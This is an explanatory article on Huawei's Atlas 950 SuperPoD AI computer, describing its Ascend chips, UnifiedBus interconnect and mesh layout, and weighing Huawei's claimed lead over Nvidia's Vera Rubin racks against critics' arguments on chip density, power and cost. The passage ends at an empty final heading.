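# Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD: the 8,192-chip design, its comparison with Nvidia, and what was delivered

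## What the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is and how it is built

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is a computer from the Chinese company Huawei for training and running large AI models. Eric Xu, then a rotating chairman of Huawei (a post that several executives hold in turn), announced it in Shanghai on 18 September 2025 in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The design joined up to 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, but the product that went on sale in September 2026 joins 1,024.

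Huawei calls an AI processor an NPU (neural processing unit), and one Ascend 950DT counts as one NPU. Huawei (2025) defines a SuperPoD as a single logical machine made up of several physical machines. In practice, it is many servers linked so closely that their processors can address one another's memory. Chinese coverage often uses "supernode" for the same thing.

### Why the chips must exchange data quickly

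A large language model does not fit on one chip, so its operators divide it among many chips, which must exchange intermediate results. Mixture-of-experts models, now the usual design for very large models, depend heavily on this exchange. They process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Many of their layers contain a large set of small subnetworks, called experts, and a routing function picks a few experts for each token.

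Suppose a layer has 256 experts, four on each of 64 chips, and the router picks eight for each token. In the dispatch step, the chip that holds the token sends a copy to every chip with a chosen expert. The experts process the token, and their results return to the original chip, which adds them up in the combine step. The next layer repeats this with a different choice of experts, and the model runs through its layers again for every new token it writes. *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nanjing University and Huawei, puts this traffic at about 47% of total run time on average.

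The individual messages are tiny. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, a token carries 7 KB, which crosses a 450 GB/s link in about 16 nanoseconds, according to *SURMA* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Conventional network hardware takes about 3 microseconds to accept the request and confirm the arrival, some two hundred times as long, so delay matters more here than link capacity. Any token may need any expert, so every chip in the group must reach every other one quickly. For this reason, Shang and colleagues argue that the whole group has to fit inside one SuperPoD.

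Scale-up means joining chips inside one tightly linked machine, and scale-out means linking separate machines over a slower network. Liu and colleagues give 392 GB per second for the scale-up links of Huawei's previous SuperPoD, compared with 50 GB per second for an ordinary scale-out network. On older clusters, with eight processors to a server, many operators had to keep each group of experts inside a single server. Huawei planned to use scale-up links to join the 8,192 chips of each SuperPoD, and a scale-out network to link 64 SuperPoDs into a "SuperCluster" of more than 520,000 chips.

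### The Ascend 950DT

Xu announced that the Ascend 950DT reaches a peak of 1 PFLOPS (a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second) in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, and the shorter format allows more operations per second at lower precision. The processor has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside it in stacks. Huawei's own HBM, called HiZQ 2.0, provides 4 TB per second of bandwidth. The links to other chips carry 2 TB per second, 2.5 times as much as on the preceding Ascend 910C. The smallest block the chip fetches from memory is 128 bytes, down from 512, which helps with small, scattered pieces of data.

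A sister chip, the Ascend 950PR, uses the same silicon die but different memory. The two chips correspond to the two stages in which a language model answers a request. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic, so the 950PR uses a cheaper memory, HiBL 1.0. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer token by token and must read its weights from memory at each step, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. The 950DT is for decode and training. Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth.

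Most of the headline figures for the full SuperPoD are one chip's figures multiplied by 8,192: 8 EFLOPS in FP8 (an EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS), 16 EFLOPS in FP4, 1,152 TB of memory and 16 PB per second of interconnect. These are sums of peak values, and a real program will reach only part of them. Xu's claim that the machine would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned 2026 system is based on such sums.

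### Racks and cables

The basic unit is a compute rack with 64 NPUs and 16 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the host programs. 陶 (2026) described the racks for the Chinese site IT168 in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, after Huawei first showed the machine in July 2026. The processors sit on blades rather than in ordinary servers, in an "orthogonal" arrangement where boards at right angles plug straight into one another without a backplane. All links inside the rack are electrical and need no cables. This eliminates more than 6,000 cables per rack, according to the technology outlet 智东西 in *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解”* (2026).

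Data travels between racks as light through optical fibre. In the full design, 128 compute racks hold the 8,192 NPUs and 32 communications racks connect them. The 160 racks occupy 1,000 square metres. 陶 writes that the communications racks contain all-optical switches, which steer light from one fibre into another without converting it to an electrical signal.

Xu named two engineering problems with a machine this wide. The first is cabling. Copper cables offer high bandwidth but can join two racks at most. Optical cables reach much further but are less reliable, and the large number of links makes failures more frequent. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's paper on the network design, cites a cluster of 100,000 processors in which something fails more than once every 30 minutes, even though each link lasts five years on average.

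The second problem is bandwidth and delay. Existing technology gave NPUs in different racks about a fifth of the bandwidth that a SuperPoD needs, and a delay of 3 microseconds at best, which Xu called 24% too slow. Part of the delay is unavoidable because light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through each metre of fibre, or about 1 microsecond for 200 metres. Xu claimed that Huawei's links reach more than 200 metres, that their optics are 100 times more reliable, and that the delay is 2.1 microseconds.

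Xu gave no measurements for these claims and did not say whether the 2.1 microseconds were for one direction or a round trip. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) gives a round trip of 3 microseconds for the 1,024-chip machine shown in July 2026. That machine is slower than the design Xu announced if his figure was for a round trip, despite being smaller, but faster if his figure was for one direction.

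### How UnifiedBus works

The links run on UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese), Huawei's protocol and hardware for joining processors and memory. Components inside a computer have long communicated over a bus, which is fast and gives direct access to memory but covers only a short distance and few devices. Separate computers communicate over a network, which can connect tens of thousands of them but adds layers of processing and therefore delay. The essay *a story of unified bus* (2025), by an engineer who worked on the early design, presents UnifiedBus as an attempt to end this division between bus and network.

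A typical GPU cluster uses PCIe between CPU and GPU, Nvidia's NVLink between the GPUs of one server, and InfiniBand or a variant of Ethernet between servers. UnifiedBus replaces all of them, so data need no translation between protocols. Liao and colleagues describe a single controller design that Huawei reuses in NPUs, CPUs and switches. Since every link has the same form, engineers can decide how much of a chip's capacity goes to links with other NPUs and how much to links with CPUs. Huawei also wants to use UnifiedBus beyond the SuperPoD. At the Hot Chips conference in 2025, it presented the protocol as a replacement even for TCP/IP, the protocol of the internet, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei to open source its UB mesh data center scale interconnect soon*.

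All the memory in a SuperPoD can share one address scheme, a feature that Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) calls unified memory addressing. To read 64 bytes from the memory of a chip in another rack, for example, a processor issues an ordinary load instruction, as it would for its own memory, with an address that belongs to the remote chip. The UnifiedBus controller, which sits on the processor's internal bus, turns the instruction into a packet and sends it to a second controller, which fetches the bytes without involving the remote CPU. The reply goes directly into the requesting processor's register. A store instruction writes to remote memory in the same way. For large transfers, the processor instead places a request in a queue and continues with other work.

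Remote direct memory access (RDMA), the established method for reading another machine's memory, takes a longer route because the network card is a peripheral behind a PCIe connection. The processor writes a request and alerts the card, the card fetches the request and later writes a notice of completion, and the processor collects the notice. These four PCIe crossings take about 1.5 of the 2 microseconds needed for a small read, while the wire takes about 0.2, according to *OpenURMA* (Li, 2026), which presents an open implementation of Huawei's protocol based on the company's public specification. In Li's simulation, a 64-byte read took about 500 nanoseconds over UnifiedBus and 2,186 over RDMA. The simulation covers two machines, so it supports the principle of the design but does not show how Huawei's own chips perform in a system of thousands.

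The controller can sit on the chip because it needs little memory. An RDMA card keeps a record for every pair of local application and remote endpoint, so *N* applications and *M* endpoints require *N* × *M* records. With 1,024 of each and 512 bytes per record, the records take up about 537 MB, far more than fits on a network card. UnifiedBus keeps one record for each local application and one for each remote machine, *N* + *M* in all, and Li puts the total at about 110 KB.

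Several mechanisms deal with failures. 智东西 lists link-level retransmission, in which a link resends any packet lost or damaged on it, and a "2+2" protection scheme for the optical modules, which convert between electrical signals and light. If an optical path drops out, the hardware detects the fault and switches to a spare path in on the order of 100 nanoseconds, according to Xu, so the running program is not interrupted. Liao and colleagues describe two further measures for lasting faults. An alert about a broken link goes directly to the chips that use it instead of passing from neighbour to neighbour, and each rack in their design has a spare 65th NPU.

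### The UB-Mesh layout

The pattern of links comes from UB-Mesh. It starts with a full mesh, a group in which every member has a direct link to every other. In the version that Liao and colleagues describe, the eight NPUs on a board form a full mesh. A rack has eight boards, and each NPU also has direct links to its counterparts on the other seven. The rack is thus an eight-by-eight grid with a full mesh along each row and column. Each NPU has 14 direct neighbours and can reach the remaining 49 through one other NPU, because the NPUs forward traffic as well as compute.

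Racks follow the same pattern. Sixteen of them in a four-by-four grid make a pod of 1,024 NPUs, which is also the size of the product on sale. The mesh ends at the pod, and large switches connect the racks of up to eight pods, or 8,192 NPUs.

Liao and colleagues chose this layout because most training traffic is local. In a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters, they found that about 97% of the data traffic came from two techniques, which split single layers and long texts across chips. Splitting layers produced more than half of the total, and that traffic usually stays among 8 to 64 neighbouring NPUs, at most one rack. The exchange between experts accounted for only 1.5%. Low delay is therefore a better argument than data volume for a SuperPoD of thousands of chips, at least in training, because the small messages between experts have to arrive quickly wherever the experts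 are.

In simulations that Liao and colleagues checked against prototype hardware, the mesh came within 7% of the training speed of a network made entirely of switches, with 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. Not all of this applies to the announced machine. The paper's design uses electrical cables between neighbouring racks, whereas Xu promised optical links between all racks. 智东西 counts more than 4,000 optical modules in the 1,024-chip product, or about four per NPU. The paper's design also deliberately gives long links less bandwidth than short ones, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's product release. The release promised 8,192 NPUs "without convergence", a phrase that in networking normally means that bandwidth does not narrow at the higher levels.

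### Why Huawei joins so many chips

Huawei builds large SuperPoDs because it cannot make the most advanced chips. Xu said the company concentrates on connecting more chips because it has no access to advanced manufacturing processes. He gave the cause only as "reasons we all know", but US export controls have cut Huawei off from the leading foreign chip factories since 2020. Work on UnifiedBus began in 2019. Xu also expects manufacturing in mainland China to lag for a relatively long time, which would make the large SuperPoD a long-term strategy.

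Huawei had already used this approach on a smaller scale in the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, launched in March 2025. That system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips over the first version of UnifiedBus and delivers up to 300 PFLOPS. *StrataCL* (2026) describes it as having 12 compute racks with 32 NPUs each and two levels of switches. Huawei had installed more than 300 of them by the time of Xu's speech, and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

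On this older machine, Liu and colleagues found that an NPU reaches the memory on its own second die in 218 nanoseconds, memory one layer of switches away in 929, and memory two layers away in 2,500. A program can use the same instructions for all three, as it would on a single computer, but it loses time if it treats them as equally near. Liu and colleagues wrote communication software that accounts for these distances and reduces waiting between steps. On up to 256 dies, it shortened the exchange between experts by as much as 52.4% and the time to generate each token by up to 11.1%.

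## Huawei's case that it surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL144

In the September 2025 speech, Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would "far exceed its counterparts across all major metrics". He compared it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL144, a rack due in the second half of 2026. By Xu's figures, Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many processors, 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory (1,152 TB) and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth (16.3 PB per second). He added that it would still be ahead "on all fronts" of the NVL576, which Nvidia planned for 2027.

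### Where the ratios come from

The Nvidia figures available at the time come from slides that NVIDIA (2025) showed at its GTC conference in March 2025. The table compares them with the announced figures for one Ascend 950DT, multiplied by 8,192.

| Measure | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | NVL144 | Ratio | NVL576 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8,192 | 144 | 56.9 | 576 | 14.2 |
| FP8 computing power | 8,192 × 1 PFLOPS = 8.2 EFLOPS | 1.2 EFLOPS | 6.8 | 5 EFLOPS | 1.6 |
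| FP4 computing power | 8,192 × 2 PFLOPS = 16.4 EFLOPS | 3.6 EFLOPS | 4.6 | 15 EFLOPS | 1.1 |
| Memory, as each company counts it | 8,192 × 144 GB = 1,180 TB | 75 TB | 15.7 | 365 TB | 3.2 |
| HBM only | 1,180 TB | 72 × 288 GB = 20.7 TB | 56.9 | 150 TB | 7.9 |
| HBM bandwidth | 8,192 × 4 TB/s = 32.8 PB/s | 72 × 13 TB/s = 0.94 PB/s | 35 | 4.6 PB/s | 7.1 |
| Scale-up interconnect | 8,192 × 2 TB/s = 16.4 PB/s | 260 TB/s | 63 | 1.5 PB/s | 10.9 |

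Apart from rounding, these figures yield all four of Huawei's ratios. For example, a rounded 8 EFLOPS divided by 1.2 gives 6.7. The figures of 1,152 TB and 1,180 TB are about the same quantity if the first counts 1,024 gigabytes to a terabyte and the second counts 1,000.

Xu did not name the number format behind the 6.7, but only the FP8 figures produce it. In FP4 the lead shrinks to 4.6 times, because Nvidia's peak triples from FP8 to FP4 while Huawei's only doubles. However, a datasheet that Nvidia issued in June 2026 labels its FP4 figure of 3.6 EFLOPS as sparse, meaning that the chip reaches it only when it can skip part of the arithmetic. The dense figure, which assumes no skipping, is 2.52 EFLOPS, and against that Huawei's FP4 lead would be 6.5 times. Xu did not say whether Huawei's own FP4 figure is dense.

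The memory ratio understates Huawei's lead. According to the same datasheet, Nvidia's 75 TB of "fast memory" consists of 20.7 TB of HBM and 54 TB of slower memory attached to the CPUs. Huawei's total is exactly 8,192 times 144 GB, so it includes only HBM and excludes any memory attached to the machine's 2,048 CPUs. Huawei's lead in HBM is 57 to 1, the same as the ratio of processors, because each Nvidia die and each Ascend 950DT has 144 GB.

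The processor count is a poor measure of performance, and it depends on what is counted as a processor. Nvidia named the rack after its 144 GPU dies, which sit in 72 packages, as SemiAnalysis pointed out when Nvidia adopted the naming. Huawei would have 114 times as many processors if each Nvidia package counted as one. The interconnect ratio mostly reflects the difference in processor count, since each Nvidia die has about 1.8 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth and each Ascend chip has 2 TB per second. Nvidia later listed a lower NVLink total of 216 TB per second on a product page, which would raise the ratio to 76.

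Xu could have chosen a different Nvidia rack for the comparison, the Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX, which NVIDIA (2025) announced nine days before the speech. It adds 144 cheaper processors, the Rubin CPX, for the prefill stage, and has 100 TB of fast memory and 8 EFLOPS of computing power, which an NVIDIA technical post specifies as FP4. Against this rack, Huawei's lead would be about 2 to 1 in FP4 and 12 to 1 in memory. Xu's choice of the plain NVL144 is defensible as the closer match, because the Atlas 950 SuperPoD also has no dedicated prefill chips. It contains only the 950DT, the chip for decode and training, and Huawei offers the 950PR separately for prefill.

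The claim about the NVL576 also holds on paper, in every row of the table. But the Atlas leads by only 9% in FP4, or 7% using Huawei's rounded figure of 16 EFLOPS, with 14 times as many processors. Huawei's advantage over that system would be mainly in memory and interconnect.

### The argument for comparing whole machines

Xu compares 160 Huawei racks with one Nvidia rack. A buyer could instead order seven NVL144s, which would have 8.4 EFLOPS in FP8, slightly more than the whole SuperPoD. Huawei's case therefore depends on the claim that seven linked racks are not equivalent to one machine.

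Xu told Yicai Global that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's and that the two companies' ecosystems also differ (*China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, 2026). He is confident in what the chips can do once Huawei joins them into SuperPoDs and clusters.

The comparison depends on the scale-up domain, the set of chips that can exchange data over scale-up links. In the NVL144, this is one rack. The GPUs share 260 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth within the rack, but the network cards that connect it to other racks provide only 28.8 TB per second, about a ninth as much, according to Nvidia's slides.

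If an operator spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model evenly over seven such racks, on average six of every seven copies of a token go to an expert in another rack. If the network cards are the bottleneck, the exchange takes about 7.7 times as long as it would if NVLink joined all seven racks, because six-sevenths of the data moves at one-ninth of the speed. The network also adds delay, which matters more for small messages. Huawei puts a round trip at 7 microseconds over conventional interconnects and 2 microseconds over UnifiedBus, according to 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026). In the 8,192-chip design, the whole exchange would stay on scale-up links.

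The operator of the Nvidia racks can avoid the slow network by keeping the whole model in each rack. Whether this works depends on the model's size and the task. At one byte per parameter, a ten-trillion-parameter model's weights take up 10 TB, about half of the HBM in one NVL144. The rest must hold, among other things, the model's stored results for all earlier tokens of every conversation it is handling. These grow with the length of the text, and 智东西 expects systems to have to store petabytes of them in future. Training takes much more memory than the weights alone, because the chips also store gradients (the corrections to each weight), the state of the optimiser that applies them, and intermediate results. To train a ten-trillion-parameter model, the operator would have to divide it among several Nvidia racks, while a SuperPoD with 1,152 TB could hold it many times over.

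Nvidia accepts the general argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the March 2025 conference, "There's no replacement for scaling up before you scale out" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Huang gives inference as the reason for "extreme scale-up" in Nvidia's own account of the event, *GTC 2025* (2025). The plan to go from 144 dies to 576 in one system follows the same logic. The two companies disagree about how large the scale-up domain has to be and whether it is worth building one from thousands of weaker chips.

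Some Chinese organisations have made Huawei's distinction part of the definition of a SuperPoD. In July 2026, Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Global Computing Consortium published a white paper with contributions from 38 organisations. It requires that processors can address memory across physical machines, 智东西 reports. Under this definition, seven Nvidia racks joined by an ordinary network would be a cluster of seven machines. How much faster the single machine would be than such a cluster would have to be measured.

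### Evidence from simulations and existing machines

Most of the evidence concerns model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak computing power that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Utilisation falls as clusters grow. In large training runs, many groups of chips each process different text with their own copy of the model, then combine their results. According to 智东西, this traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The chips can do some of the communication while they calculate, but must wait for the rest. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Huawei's simulations, communication may take more than 40% of training time, and utilisation is often below 30%.

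Huawei's main result in favour of large SuperPoDs also comes from a simulation. The company's Markov Laboratory modelled two clusters of 100,000 chips, one made of conventional 8-chip servers and the other of 4,000-chip SuperPoDs. 智东西 reports that utilisation was 2.75 times as high in the SuperPoD cluster, but it doesn't name the model being trained or give the speed of either cluster's network.

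A second, lower figure comes from Huawei's September 2026 conference, where the company said that UnifiedBus raises utilisation in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, which is 1.75 times as high. 智东西 does not say whether Huawei simulated or measured this. The two results may rest on different assumptions, or someone may have changed "1.75 times as high" to "1.75 times higher", which would give 2.75. Applied to the same 20%, the larger multiple would raise utilisation to 55%, well above Huawei's 35%.

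Even if its results are accurate, the simulation does not test the claim about the NVL144, because its baseline is a server with 8 chips, whereas Nvidia's rack already joins 72 packages. Much of the gain may come from going from 8 chips to several dozen, as the local traffic pattern in Huawei's own UB-Mesh paper suggests. Huawei's figures do not include a comparison between scale-up domains of 72 packages and 8,192 chips, which would test Xu's claim directly.

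Measurements on real hardware come from the older Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which Huawei Cloud offers as a service called CloudMatrix384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on it. The system separates prefill from decode and, during decode, distributes the experts over many NPUs, which is the use Huawei's argument is about.

The tests by Liu and colleagues on the A3 suggest that even a much faster exchange between experts shortens the time per token by about a tenth at best. Those gains came from better software on unchanged hardware, so they are only a rough guide to what faster links would bring. The tests were also too small to show problems that appear only among thousands of chips, such as frequent link failures.

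### The throughput claims

Xu also said the full machine would process 4.91 million tokens per second in training, 17 times as many as Huawei's earlier Atlas 900 A3, and generate 19.6 million per second in inference, 26.5 times as many. Xu gave no throughput for any Nvidia system.

The speech named no model or test conditions, except that the inference figure relies on FP4. The training figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (one that the token passes through). For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 4.91 million tokens per second would require 2.9 EFLOPS, or 36% of the machine's FP8 peak, which would be good by the standards of Huawei's utilisation figures. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, the same throughput would use only 11% of the peak.

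Xu also did not say how fast each user would receive tokens at the total inference throughput he gave. An operator can raise total throughput by processing more requests together, but each user then waits longer for every token. Nvidia's March 2025 slides therefore plot throughput against tokens per second for a single user.

The claimed gains are more modest per chip. The Atlas 950 design has 21.3 times as many chips as the A3, so a 17-fold gain in training means that each new chip would process about 20% fewer tokens than each old one (roughly 600 per second against 750), even though its peak is higher (1 PFLOPS in FP8 against about 0.78). Huawei may have assumed a larger model for the new machine, or it may have expected the larger system to be less efficient. In inference, each new chip would generate about 24% more tokens than each old one, although its FP4 peak is more than two and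 a half times the older chip's. A gain that small is plausible for decode, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed.

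## The case against the comparison: chips, racks and power

Critics object that Xu's comparison sets 160 racks of weaker chips against a single rack, and that the buyer has to house, power and cool all 160. Strand Consult's *Huawei vs. Nvidia*, a guest post from the research firm Radio Free Mobile, calculates that five Nvidia NVL144 racks would reach 18 EFLOPS in FP4, more than the whole SuperPoD. They would take up 4.8 square metres of floor, one thirty-second of the 153.6 square metres needed for Huawei's 160 racks. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, also compares five racks with 160 and says the design has many chips but not so much computing throughput.

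The estimate of five racks is slightly too low because the 18 EFLOPS depend on Nvidia's sparse figure. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that many engineers doubt the sparse mode will work well. By the dense figure, an operator would need seven Nvidia racks, the same number as for 8 EFLOPS in FP8, and Huawei would still need 23 times as many.

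### Nvidia's finished product

Nvidia changed its rack's name and specifications after Xu's speech. According to Chu and colleagues, the company went back to counting packages instead of dies in late December 2025, and the same rack is now called the Vera Rubin NVL72.

An Ascend 950 package also holds two compute dies, according to the research group Epoch AI. Xu's ratio of 56.8 is therefore the number of Huawei packages divided by the number of Nvidia dies. Counting either packages or dies for both companies gives a ratio of 114.

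The table compares the announced 8,192-chip design with Nvidia's rack, first as Nvidia described it in March 2025 and then as Nvidia now lists it.

| Measure | Nvidia, March 2025 | Nvidia, current | Huawei's lead then | Huawei's lead now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 144 dies | 72 packages | 57 | 114 |
| FP8 computing power | 1.2 EFLOPS | 1.26 EFLOPS | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| HBM bandwidth | 0.94 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s | 35 | 23 |
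| Scale-up interconnect | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 63 | 76 |

Nvidia's final figures hardly affect the claim as Xu stated it. His ratio for computing power falls slightly, those for processors and interconnect rise, and the one for memory stays the same. The large change is in HBM bandwidth, which Xu did not compare. Nvidia raised its target from 13 to 22 TB per second per package to catch up with AMD. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that memory makers were struggling to meet that target and that the first shipments would probably come closer to 20. Nvidia now lists 19.2. It also lowered its interconnect figure recently, having still given 260 TB per second in July 2026.

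By then, Nvidia had racks running at the cloud companies CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that the NVL72 had shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. The Nvidia system in Xu's comparison was therefore on the market by December 2026, while Huawei was selling a 1,024-chip version of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

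### Chip against chip, rack against rack

Huawei says one Ascend 950DT reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8, while one Nvidia Rubin package reaches 17.5 PFLOPS. The gap in interconnect bandwidth is much smaller, with 2 TB per second for the Ascend and 3 TB per second for Rubin.

Epoch AI traces much of the computing gap to manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, fits about 224 million. Huawei also uses small dies of about 400 square millimetres, which Epoch AI thinks is because large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and defects are costly on a less mature process. Rubin's two dies are roughly 850 square millimetres each, about as large as the production equipment allows. With about half the density and half the area, each Huawei die has about a quarter as many transistors as a Rubin die. Differences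 in the arithmetic units, clock speed and power would have to account for the rest of the computing gap.

The gap also depends on the number format. Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's main arithmetic units only for FP4 and FP8, according to Chu and colleagues. In 16-bit formats, which many training runs still use, a Rubin package is about eight times as fast as an Ascend 950DT.

Huawei has since published specifications for the compute rack it sells, which holds 64 NPUs, as in the full design. The rack reaches 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, or 0.92 PFLOPS per NPU, slightly less than Xu announced. An Nvidia rack reaches 1,260 PFLOPS, 21 times as much. At Huawei's published figure, 128 compute racks would total 7.5 EFLOPS, the same as six Nvidia racks.

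### Power

Xu gave no power figure in 2025, but Huawei's later material allows two estimates. 智东西 reports 950 W for each NPU module, or 7.8 MW for the 8,192 NPUs alone. Huawei lists a 100 kW supply for each compute rack and says the rack uses about that much, which sets a ceiling of 12.8 MW for 128 racks. The compute racks would probably draw between 7.8 and 12.8 MW, since their CPUs, memory and switches also need power. Neither figure includes cooling or the 32 communications racks, which would add 3.2 MW if they drew as much as compute racks. No independent estimate for the full machine appears to have been published.

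Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin packages into a whole data centre of 100 MW, which works out to 2.5 kW per package and 180 kW per rack. Seven racks would need about 1.3 MW, a tenth of Huawei's ceiling. The next table uses these two rack figures and Huawei's published specifications, so its last column is an estimate.

| Measure | Huawei compute rack | Nvidia rack | Nvidia's lead per package | Per rack | Per kilowatt |
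|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 computing power | 58.8 PFLOPS | 1,260 PFLOPS | 19 | 21 | 12 |
| 16-bit computing power | 31.1 PFLOPS | 288 PFLOPS | 8.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| HBM bandwidth | 256 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Scale-up interconnect | 108 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The factor of 12 may be too high. A Rubin package can draw up to 2.3 kW, according to Chu and colleagues, which would leave only 0.2 kW of Nvidia's 2.5 kW for everything else in the building. Nvidia probably assumes a lower-power setting, such as the 1.8 kW one Chu and colleagues describe, but still counts the full peak performance. Huawei's racks may also draw less than their supply allows. If only the processors are counted, at their maximum power, Nvidia reaches 7.6 PFLOPS per kilowatt and Huawei 0.97, a factor of 8. Nvidia's lead of 8 to 12 times is large but well below the 23-to-1 difference in racks,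 because each Nvidia rack draws more power than a Huawei one.

Huawei's disadvantage in computing power per watt has grown since the Atlas 900 A3. Nvidia's competing system at the time, the GB200 NVL72, delivered 2.6 times as much per watt as the A3 according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), and 2.3 times as much according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Those figures are presumably for 16-bit arithmetic, because the A3's chips have no native FP8 support. Nvidia's comparable lead is now about fivefold. Huawei's own 16-bit efficiency has not improved. The A3 delivered 0.54 PFLOPS per kilowatt, based on the 559 kW power figure in the commentator Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, while the new rack delivers 0.31 at its full power supply, or 0.51 if only the NPUs' power is counted.

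Huawei's defenders reply that China has plenty of electricity, a point that Patel and colleagues already made about the A3. This is a good answer for a single SuperPoD. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, enough for the compute racks of 13 full SuperPoDs. But the compute racks of the planned SuperCluster, which combines 64 SuperPoDs, could draw 819 MW. That is nearly five times Horinger's present capacity and more than twice the 351 MW that Epoch AI projects for early 2028. Even with ample national supply, someone would first have to build a site of that size.

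### The network between the chips

Epoch AI also disputes that the sizes of the two scale-up domains, 72 packages for Nvidia and 8,192 chips for Huawei, are comparable. Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, in which all packages can send data at full speed at the same time, to any destination. Epoch AI argues that Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips and must use a hierarchy like that of UB-Mesh, in which traffic between distant chips shares links and might have to queue.

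If that is right, Huawei's 2 TB per second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. The data may reach a distant chip more slowly, and the 16 PB per second total, which adds up 8,192 such links, has the same limitation. The useful figure would be the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published it.

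Huawei's promise of 8,192 NPUs "without convergence" is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account, and only the missing bandwidth figure could settle the question. A hierarchy need not reduce speed much if software keeps the heaviest traffic local, as Huawei's own simulations of UB-Mesh suggest. Epoch AI also expects that spreading a model's experts over many chips could suit the SuperPoD, because the messages are small. It considers large systems arguably Huawei's most competitive area.

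The research firm Forrester has been more enthusiastic. Its *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* praised the A3's "flat" network, which has no hierarchical hops and used 6,912 optical modules for 384 NPUs. That is 18 modules per NPU, compared with about four in the new SuperPoD, so the praise may not apply to the newer machine. After the 2025 speech, Forrester analyst Charlie Dai described the new SuperPoD as a breakthrough in systems rather than chips, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*, which matches Xu's view.

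Larger machines are also harder to build. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its previous 72-package rack, and Huawei's design has more than 100 times as many chips.

### Cost and access to Nvidia's chips

Radio Free Mobile argues that 160 racks must cost far more to build and run than five, and that Chinese companies would not choose Huawei if the state did not require it. But the number of racks is a poor guide to price. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which is from the generation before Rubin. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 computing power per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. The calculation leaves out the network, the building and the electricity, which would all count against Huawei. *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* (Liu, Caixin Global,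 2026) reports that complexity, high costs and weak demand cast doubt on the large-scale use of Chinese SuperPoDs in general.

Buyers in China have limited access to Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter after October 2026 excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). US export controls are not the only obstacle, as GuruFocus reported in 2025 that Nvidia had licences to sell its weaker H20 chip in China but had not shipped any, citing government guidance. A buyer who cannot get an NVL72 has good reason to consider a SuperPoD, even if it needs more racks.

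That is a reason to buy Huawei's machine, but not evidence that it surpasses Nvidia's. Epoch AI says Chinese AI companies still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The argument also depends on export policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

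Buyers elsewhere have more choice. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes Huawei as a serious contender for many of them and reports that customers mentioned its affordability. It also warns that companies that operate in countries restricting Huawei's technology may face regulatory problems.

### Peak figures and actual speed

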